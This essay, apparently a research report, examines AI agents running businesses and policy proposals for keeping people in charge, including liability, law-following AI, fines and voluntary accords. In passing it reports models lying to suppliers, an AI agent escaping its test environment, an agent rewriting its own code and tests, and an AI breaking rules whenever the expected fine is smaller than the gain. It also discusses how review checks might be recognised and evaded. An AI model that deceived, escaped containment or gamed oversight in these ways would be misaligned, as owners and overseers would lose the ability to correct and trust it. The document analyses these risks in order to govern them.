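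### Agents that manage other agents

A sizable company would need many agents, and a person or an AI to manage them. At Andon Labs, a lead agent already acts as chief executive while others handle purchasing, customers and deliveries, according to Fortune (2026). When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers.

An AI manager does not necessarily keep another AI's mistakes in check. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, partly to stop Claudius giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. On some nights the two agents drifted into messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks Cash shared many of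 Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

Fama and Jensen valued having one party propose decisions and another approve them, but this separation is much less useful if both make the same mistakes. Anthropic had more success with an agent that designed merchandise, and it credits that success partly to a clear division of roles.

A team of agents can also behave less safely than one agent working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues compared the two on software and consulting tasks and traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

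These remedies are familiar from human companies and easy to apply. They also suggest that an owner can't judge an automated company by testing its agents one at a time. But a safety lead in a team of agents is still an agent, and a person would have to catch any problem it missed.

### Three businesses under one AI chief executive

Skyfall AI is a start-up whose founders previously sold a deep learning company to Microsoft. In July 2026 it was planning to buy a small online business for up to $1 million and double its revenue within six months, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). An AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would sign the acquisition papers, set up the banking and file the taxes.

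By November Skyfall AI had bought three businesses and put them under a system called Steve, which it describes as the world's first AI chief executive. The company reports in a press release that monthly revenue at the first business grew 2.3 times over the last quarter, and that revenue at the second stabilised after declining for five years. The third had joined only a week earlier.

The company reported these results itself while advertising Steve and looking for five more start-ups to buy. The release gives the first business's growth but not its starting revenue, and a very small business can more than double its revenue with a few new customers. Steve had been running the business for a little over two months, so some of a full quarter's growth may have come before Steve took over. A comparison with a similar business run by people would have been useful.

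Skyfall says the owner stays in charge through a "policy engine", which compares each of Steve's decisions with a list of rules before Steve acts. The engine either lets the decision go ahead, lets it go ahead and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner could let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 by itself. The owner also sets the goals and makes what Skyfall calls business-critical decisions, a larger human role than the July plan described.

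Rules like this limit single decisions better than they limit the direction of a business. A thousand refunds of $30 come to $30,000, and the rule would allow each one unless another rule capped the total. Steve could also change a company's character through hundreds of small choices about prices and advertising that never reached the owner. Besides the owner's rules, the policy engine applies rules learned over time, and Steve rewrites its own code, tests and planning. Skyfall says these changes must stay within the owner's limits. An owner would need to know whether a learned rule could override one of hers, and would probably have to rely on the developer's assurance.

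### AI in the boardroom

Large companies have been more cautious, at least in public. Directors mostly use AI to summarise board papers and tidy up minutes, according to Birchall's *Bots in the boardroom* (2026). But one director asks an AI to argue against every acquisition, one chief executive has it play an activist investor, and some boards have reportedly used it to break a deadlock. In April, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 index to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board.

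Directors otherwise depend on managers for most of what they know, so an AI that produces arguments against management could help them, but only if the directors control it. A chief executive who chose the board's AI would be choosing part of his own supervision. When the head of Diligent, which makes software for boards, described its new board bot to one chief executive, the executive said, half joking, "I want to make them nervous," and was keen to replace a couple of directors with AI.

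In a survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should keep making. The survey came from Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards and so benefits if they think the question is urgent. Even if the figure is accurate, it shows only that these boards are discussing the question, not that they have decided it.

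A few boards have given an AI a vote. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed an AI called SKAI to its board in 2025, and SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. One vote among several gives an AI little formal power. It would have much more influence if the other directors tended to follow it, but the board's minutes wouldn't show whether they did.

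*AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (Mudassir, Munir and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 344 people, mostly students but also senior bank executives, and GPT-4o each ran a simulated car company as chief executive. GPT-4o beat the best people on most measures, including profit. But the simulated board fired it sooner, because it planned too tightly around normal conditions and coped badly with sudden shocks such as a collapse in demand. GPT-4o is now several generations old, but the result still illustrates how an AI manager could outperform people in ordinary years and then fail completely when conditions change suddenly.

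Some heads of AI companies say they expect AI to take their jobs eventually. Sam Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen in November 2025 that he would be ashamed if OpenAI weren't the first big company with an AI chief executive. The same month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the BBC that his job might be one of the easier ones for AI to do one day. Both men sell the technology that would replace them, so their remarks are partly advertising. Altman also treats handing over the top job as a race to win, an attitude that worries people like Andrew Critch.

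### AI that helps to build AI

The companies that make AI use it heavily themselves. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress.

The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more excited a month later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements don't necessarily conflict. AI could do much of the work on each new model while the overall pace stayed the same, perhaps because each improvement is harder than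 the last.

Engineers at both Anthropic and OpenAI were using AI heavily about a year ago, according to company figures that measure different things. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) reports a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, but most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. OpenAI said in October 2025 that almost all its new code came from engineers who used Codex, its coding agent. Today's models are much stronger, so the share of work that people can fully delegate has probably grown.

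Figures like these measure who does the work but not who chooses it. An engineer who tells an agent to fix a particular fault has chosen the task, even if the agent writes every line. If the agent also searched for faults, ranked them and suggested which to fix first, the engineer would be like a director who picks from an AI's shortlist. Both cases could appear in Google's statistics as a change that a person steered.

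Public evidence of AI taking over is thinnest for the allocation of money and computing power. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a Google coding agent that found a better rule for fitting jobs onto the machines in the company's data centres. The rule recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide, but people still decide which projects get computing power.

Management decisions may matter more than writing code. Google DeepMind credited the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. Executives approve such spending, and Anthropic's leaders committed to hundreds of billions of dollars in future leases. An AI may well have prepared the forecasts behind these commitments. If so, it could have had considerable real authority over them, which counts of AI-written code would not include.

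### Robots that build robots

Robot makers automated their factories long before anyone considered automating their management. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build other robots since 2001, in a factory that can run unattended for up to 30 days, according to *Fade to Black* (Null and Caulfield, 2003). The Swiss company ABB opened a factory in Shanghai in 2022 where robots also make robots.

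Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. The American start-up Figure announced its BotQ factory in March 2025, when it planned to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year on the first production line and to use its own robots to help build them. Elon Musk has similar hopes for Tesla's Optimus. In China, UBTech has sent its Walker S humanoids to the factories of carmakers such as BYD to do jobs like sorting parts and carrying boxes. These plans and pilots are weak evidence of how much of a humanoid robot other humanoids assemble.

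Automating production doesn't by itself automate management. Fanuc's robots have built robots for a quarter of a century, yet people still decide how many to make, what to charge and where to build the next factory. Software schedules production in most modern plants, but it does so to meet targets set by managers.

Fanuc's example offers only limited reassurance, because its robots could not plan a factory. A company like Tesla could connect its factory robots to an AI that forecasts demand, orders parts and proposes expansion. If those proposals were usually right, the company could automate its planning much faster than its assembly, because planning software needs no new machinery.

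### Which decisions have passed to AI

The table separates what AI has publicly taken over from what people have kept.

| Decision | What AI does in documented cases | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, stock and orders | Decides, in small shops | Budgets and, in Project Vend, approval of each purchase |
| Hiring and firing | Interviews and makes offers; recommended one dismissal | Legal employment and the final say on dismissal |
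| Emails to customers | Tests different versions and adopts the best, by Skyfall's account of Steve | Limits and goals |
| Writing software | Does most of it at Google DeepMind | Steering or contributing to most changes |
| Board votes | Votes at Kazakhstan's wealth fund | The other votes |
| Large investments | May supply analysis | The decision |
| A company's aims and its top manager | No established case | The decision |

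AI has mainly taken over decisions that are frequent, low-stakes and easy to reverse, as competition would lead one to expect. The trials therefore haven't tested the hardest part of control, which is replacing an AI that the business depends on. Andon Labs can replace Luna, the AI that manages its shop, whenever it likes, because the shop doesn't depend on Luna and hardly anybody would notice if the shop closed for a week.

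The bottom two rows may be unreliable. A trial of an AI shopkeeper attracts publicity, so its operators publish the logs. But a large company whose executives had stopped questioning an AI's investment plans would have no reason to announce it, and might not realize it had happened. Its directors would still approve each plan, so outsiders would classify the decision as human.

The amount an AI may spend without asking would measure its authority better than its job title does. That amount was zero in Project Vend, while Luna had $100,000 for an entire shop. Companies could report this limit and how often people reject the AI's larger proposals. If the limit rose every year while rejections fell towards zero, shareholders would have some warning that authority was shifting to the AI, even if the same people still held every top job.

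## Rules that could keep people in charge despite competition

To stay under human control, a company could limit what its AI may spend without asking and pay people to check everything above the limit. A rival without a limit would act faster and employ fewer people. Any proposal to keep people in charge should therefore be judged by whether companies that follow it fall behind those that don't.

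### One company's promise and a rule for every company

Suppose two robot makers each earn $1 billion a year if both let AI manage everything. Keeping people who can overrule the AI costs a company $100 million a year, and a company that does so alone loses another $200 million in profit to its rival. The owners of each company would give up $150 million a year to stay in control.

| Who keeps people in charge | This company's profit | Profit plus what control is worth to its owners |
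|---|---|---|
| Both companies | $900 million | $1,050 million |
| Only the rival | $1,200 million | $1,200 million |
| Only this company | $700 million | $850 million |
| Neither | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |

Whatever the rival does, this company's owners are $150 million better off letting the people go. The rival's owners are in the same position, so both companies automate and end up with $1,000 million each instead of the $1,050 million they would have preferred. A promise by one company doesn't change these figures, so its managers have a reason to break it every year. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. A rule that binds both companies can get them the better result if someone enforces it.

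These owners wouldn't want such a rule if they valued control at less than $100 million a year. They would then prefer both companies to automate, and only the public would have a reason to object.

A company can usually avoid a rule about who may manage it, such as Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers, by registering in another state or country. Some countries instead apply the law of a company's "real seat", the place where its day-to-day management happens. That works when the managers are people with offices and homes, but a company run by software could put its management wherever the rules were loosest.

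A rule that applies to everyone who sells in a country is harder to escape, because a company would have to give up its customers there. Complying can still lose the company business elsewhere. If a robot maker employed human managers to comply with a European rule, it would also bear that cost when competing in Asia, where some rivals might not have the same expense. It could try to limit the cost by setting up a European subsidiary with human directors while an AI at the parent company made the decisions. The rule would therefore have to cover the parent company too.

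### Making automated companies pay for harm

In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), the law professors Armour and Eidenmüller expected competition to eventually force companies to operate without human decision-makers, starting with subsidiaries that do one narrow job. A taxi firm, for example, could put each self-driving car into a separate company run by an algorithm. If a car injured somebody, the victim could normally claim only what that company owned, which might be little more than the car.

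Armour and Eidenmüller first propose requiring the founders of a company controlled by an algorithm to declare in advance that its goals fall within a range the law permits. If the company later strayed outside that range, the state would wind it up. They ask, for instance, whether the law should let an automated company run a nuclear power plant mainly to raise its share price quickly. But they don't want officials to choose which companies seem socially acceptable, because the uncertainty would deter risky but profitable investments.

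This check relies on their view that algorithms pursue the goals they are given "precisely and thoroughly". That described most business software reasonably well in 2020, but it fits today's AI managers poorly. Andon Labs gave every model in its vending machine test the same goal, and only some of them lied to suppliers. Founders could honestly declare a permitted goal and still be wrong about how their AI would pursue it.

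The second proposal is strict liability, which means the company pays for unlawful harm its algorithm causes even if nobody was careless. Armour and Eidenmüller argue that victims who had to prove negligence would often get nothing. In an abstract on LexBlog, Mark Geistfeld says mainstream legal theory is biased towards strict liability for AI. A company may not have enough money to pay damages, so Armour and Eidenmüller would make automated companies buy liability insurance before they could register. The minimum cover might depend on the type of business.

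The size of that minimum can affect whether a company keeps an AI manager. In the earlier example, the AI saves $50 million a year but has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 billion disaster. Suppose that outsiders suffer the damage. A company with only $200 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $4 million a year. If it had to insure the full $5 billion, the premium would be at least $100 million a year, and it would go back to human managers. If the law required only $500 million of cover, the premium could be as low as $10 million, and the AI would still be well worth using. At that rate, the minimum would have to be about $2.3 billion before the company gave up its AI.

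An insurer can also judge the size of the risk better than a single board can. A board might see no disaster for ten years, while an insurer that covered 100 such companies would expect about two a year. But if all 100 used the same AI model, the disasters might happen at the same time and bankrupt the insurer.

As an alternative, Armour and Eidenmüller suggest making shareholders pay whatever the company can't, in proportion to their holdings and without limit. In the example, $4.8 billion of the damage would remain unpaid after the company had lost everything, so the owner of 1% of the shares would owe $48 million. Large investment funds would then have a strong reason to find out what the company's AI was doing. But it is hard to find shareholders who can pay, because owners can hide behind chains of foreign companies.

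Both schemes do fairly well on the competitive test. A careful company pays a lower premium, and one with human managers doesn't need the special insurance, so neither falls behind competitors by being careful. But because the insurance requirement would apply only to companies without human directors, a company could avoid it by appointing one who signed everything.

Neither scheme requires people to be in charge. If AI managers became safer than human ones, insurers would charge less to companies that used them. Liability rules protect outsiders from a badly run automated company, but they don't help owners change the aims of a well-run one.

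### AI that refuses illegal orders

Hans Moravec wanted to build corporate law into automated companies. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) similarly propose that companies design AI agents to obey human laws. Their proposal covers agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts can. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, explains that such a system obeys the law even if the person it works for doesn't want it to, and interprets the law as it would apply to a human. Such an agent would refuse a chief executive's order to fix prices with a competitor.

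Law-following AI agents would have legal duties without being legal persons, so they would not acquire a person's full rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds an existing parallel in Spain, which recognises certain entities without legal personality.

AI agents that follow the law would replace a check that automation removes. Employees can refuse or report an illegal order, but merely obedient AI agents would carry it out. Law-following agents could also make owners' formal powers more effective, because they would follow company law too. If a board lawfully dismissed a chief executive, her AI agents would have to stop taking her orders.

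A company that voluntarily adopted AI agents that won't break the law could lose ground because, as Dan Hendrycks argues, an AI that only tries not to get caught has more options. A rule requiring law-abiding agents would therefore have to cover every company, and the easiest way would be to impose it on the few developers whose models most companies use. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that agents obey the law before entrusting them with state power. Companies could demand the same proof from their suppliers, but some would probably prefer a foreign model that was less strict about the law.

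However, most of the ways people could lose control of a company are legal. For example, a board could approve every proposal its AI makes, and a law-following AI would carry them all out. The law is also often vague, so an AI that refuses orders it considers illegal is interpreting the law for its owners, which gives it some authority over them. The owners would need a quick way to take a disputed refusal to a human lawyer or a court.

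### A person who has to approve

A rule could require a named person to approve certain decisions, such as changes to the instructions that set the AI's aims, purchases of other companies, and spending above a fixed amount. It would also have to guarantee that person enough time and staff, since people otherwise tend to approve recommendations they don't understand.

Armour and Eidenmüller are sceptical of a similar requirement, that companies have human directors. They call the usual argument for it, based on transparency and accountability, weak. They also point out that most legal systems already let a company, rather than a person, act as the general partner that runs a partnership. But another reason to require human approval is to keep somebody able to correct the company. This reason becomes stronger if, as they predict, setting goals becomes the central problem in governing automated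 companies.

The staff would cost a large company very little. If 200 decisions a year needed approval and each took 40 hours to examine, the work would take about five full-time people. At $300,000 each, they would cost $1.5 million, or 0.003% of revenue at a company that takes in $50 billion. A small firm with $10 million in revenue would spend 15% of it on the same staff, so small firms would need an exemption or a lighter requirement.

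If a company's revenue triples every year, being a week behind means about 2% less revenue, so delay would cost it more than salaries. Companies under the same rule would all wait, so none would fall behind the others, but they could fall behind a foreign competitor that didn't have to wait. This is a good reason to keep the list of decisions short.

The hardest part is checking that the approval is real. An inspector could mix deliberately flawed proposals with the AI's own and count how many the reviewer caught. This would measure the reviewer's attention and also make it cheaper to maintain. In the earlier example of a reviewer paid for each mistake found, planting flaws in a tenth of the proposals would cut the necessary reward from $100,000 to about $1,000, although the company would have to pay it much more often.

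Planted flaws can test only for mistakes that the inspector has thought of. A reviewer might catch every false figure and still miss a slow change in the company's direction. An AI that wrote proposals might also learn to recognise the planted ones, so the company would have to keep the test results from it.

### When a fine is large enough

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if breaking it costs more than it gains. Let G be the gain, F the fine and p the chance that the authorities catch the company and impose the fine. The fine deters the company only if

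pF > G.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion.

| Breaches punished | Expected fine, and so the largest gain it can deter |
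|---|---|
| All | $1.5 billion |
| 1 in 3 | $0.5 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $150 million |
| 1 in 50 | $30 million |

These fines apply to providers of general-purpose models that breach their duties under the Act. Those duties don't prohibit automated management, so a company would not breach them just by letting an AI set all its budgets. The figures only show how well a fine of this size would work if legislators attached it to a rule about management.

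A $1.5 billion fine would probably be too small to deter a company from illegally automating its management. If automation saved the company $400 million a year and the authorities took three years to notice, it would gain $1.2 billion, while a one-in-three chance of punishment would make the expected fine $0.5 billion. The actual chance would probably be well below one in three, because a decision that a director approved without reading looks much the same on paper as one she studied for a week.

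Legislators could instead set the fine as a multiple of the company's gain from the breach. If the authorities punish one breach in ten, a fine of more than ten times the gain is enough to deter a company of any size, although somebody has to estimate the gain. The Commission's power to restrict access to the European market could deter more than its fines. A company that earned a quarter of its $50 billion annual revenue in Europe would stand to lose $12.5 billion a year, and its rivals would pick up the customers.

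Another option is to punish the individuals who break the rules. Several US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for those who make or use advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their concern is misuse such as cyberattacks, not who manages a company. But the same approach could make a rule requiring human approval much harder for executives to ignore, because they can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders as they can a fine.

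An AI manager might be more calculating about fines than a person would. Many executives obey the law partly because they think they should, while an AI told only to maximise profit could check every day whether the gain from breaking a rule exceeded the expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it), and break the rule as soon as it did. Fines and law-following AI therefore work better together than either does alone.

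### What six companies agreed at the White House

The rules that the leading American AI companies have accepted so far are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

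1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

In December the companies agreed on deadlines of 31 December for forming the internal teams and hiring the auditors, and 31 January 2027 for setting minimum standards for their controls, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They only "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have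 no deadline for finishing their work.

The Accord probably does little harm to companies that keep to it, because audits are cheap compared with developing AI and six of the main rivals have promised the same. But a company that dropped out would face no legal penalty. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

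Only the fourth layer concerns who runs the companies. It gives some directors a regular reason to ask about the company's AI and lets them get answers from people outside management. None of the four layers requires human managers or limits what an AI may decide inside the company. The committee's independence also depends on who chooses the directors, and Musk chooses them at SpaceX, which owns xAI.

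Competition can also limit what outside audits make public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR had seen this evidence and could say publicly that Anthropic had removed it, but the public still had to take much of the assessment on trust.

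If the law required every company to publish the same facts, disclosure would put each one at less of a disadvantage, because it would also learn about its rivals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides up its computing power. The measure of oversight comes closest to measuring human control. The figures on computing power would be more useful if companies also reported which person or AI had proposed the division.

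### Shared limits on how capable AI becomes

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies keep humanity in control by agreeing on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their argument that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from its test environment.

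The proposal starts from the right problem but leaves out most of what a binding rule needs. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies followed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own figures on a closely related measure and offered to work on shared ones. But he objected that perplexity misses what models learn in the second stage of training, where they practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. He worries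 that the limit would encourage companies to stay within it while making their models far more capable in that second stage.

Kaplan also writes that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants this written into law. Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include audits, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development completely.

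Neither OpenAI's proposal nor Kaplan's reply deals with who manages the companies. A model below the limit could still set a company's budgets and choose its staff. But a limit would help indirectly. If no company could use a model above a certain level, none could gain an advantage by handing its management to a better one, and the gap between the AI and the people checking it would stop growing for a while. That would give legislators time to write the rules about management that would still be needed.

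### Whether competition law stands in the way

American antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell, and an agreement among AI companies to develop their models more slowly could look very much like such a restriction. In September 2026 Amodei asked for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chair, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion, but his agency enforces antitrust law, and he is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the Accord's deadlines.

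That same month, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies had made subscriptions less valuable by coordinating a slowdown. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers don't object to the companies asking the government for rules. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging".

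Suspicion of an antitrust exemption is reasonable, since a few leading companies that agreed to slow down could also protect their lead and charge higher prices. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. An exemption might not be necessary. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks its contributors whether existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel. Agreeing on how to test for dangerous behaviour is probably much safer legally than agreeing on when to release a product.

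Companies could try to avoid the problem by each adopting the common limits separately, which is how Kaplan describes the original idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. This lowers the legal risk because there may be no agreement to challenge. But without an agreement, nobody could hold a company to its limits, and its rivals could again profit from ignoring theirs.

The exemption the companies sought was for slowing AI development, not for keeping people in management. If they agreed that every large decision must wait for a person, all their costs would rise, and customers who paid more as a result might sue them, as the subscribers did. A law requiring the same thing would avoid this risk, because each company would be obeying the state instead of making a deal with its competitors. It would also bind companies that had never wanted to join the agreement.
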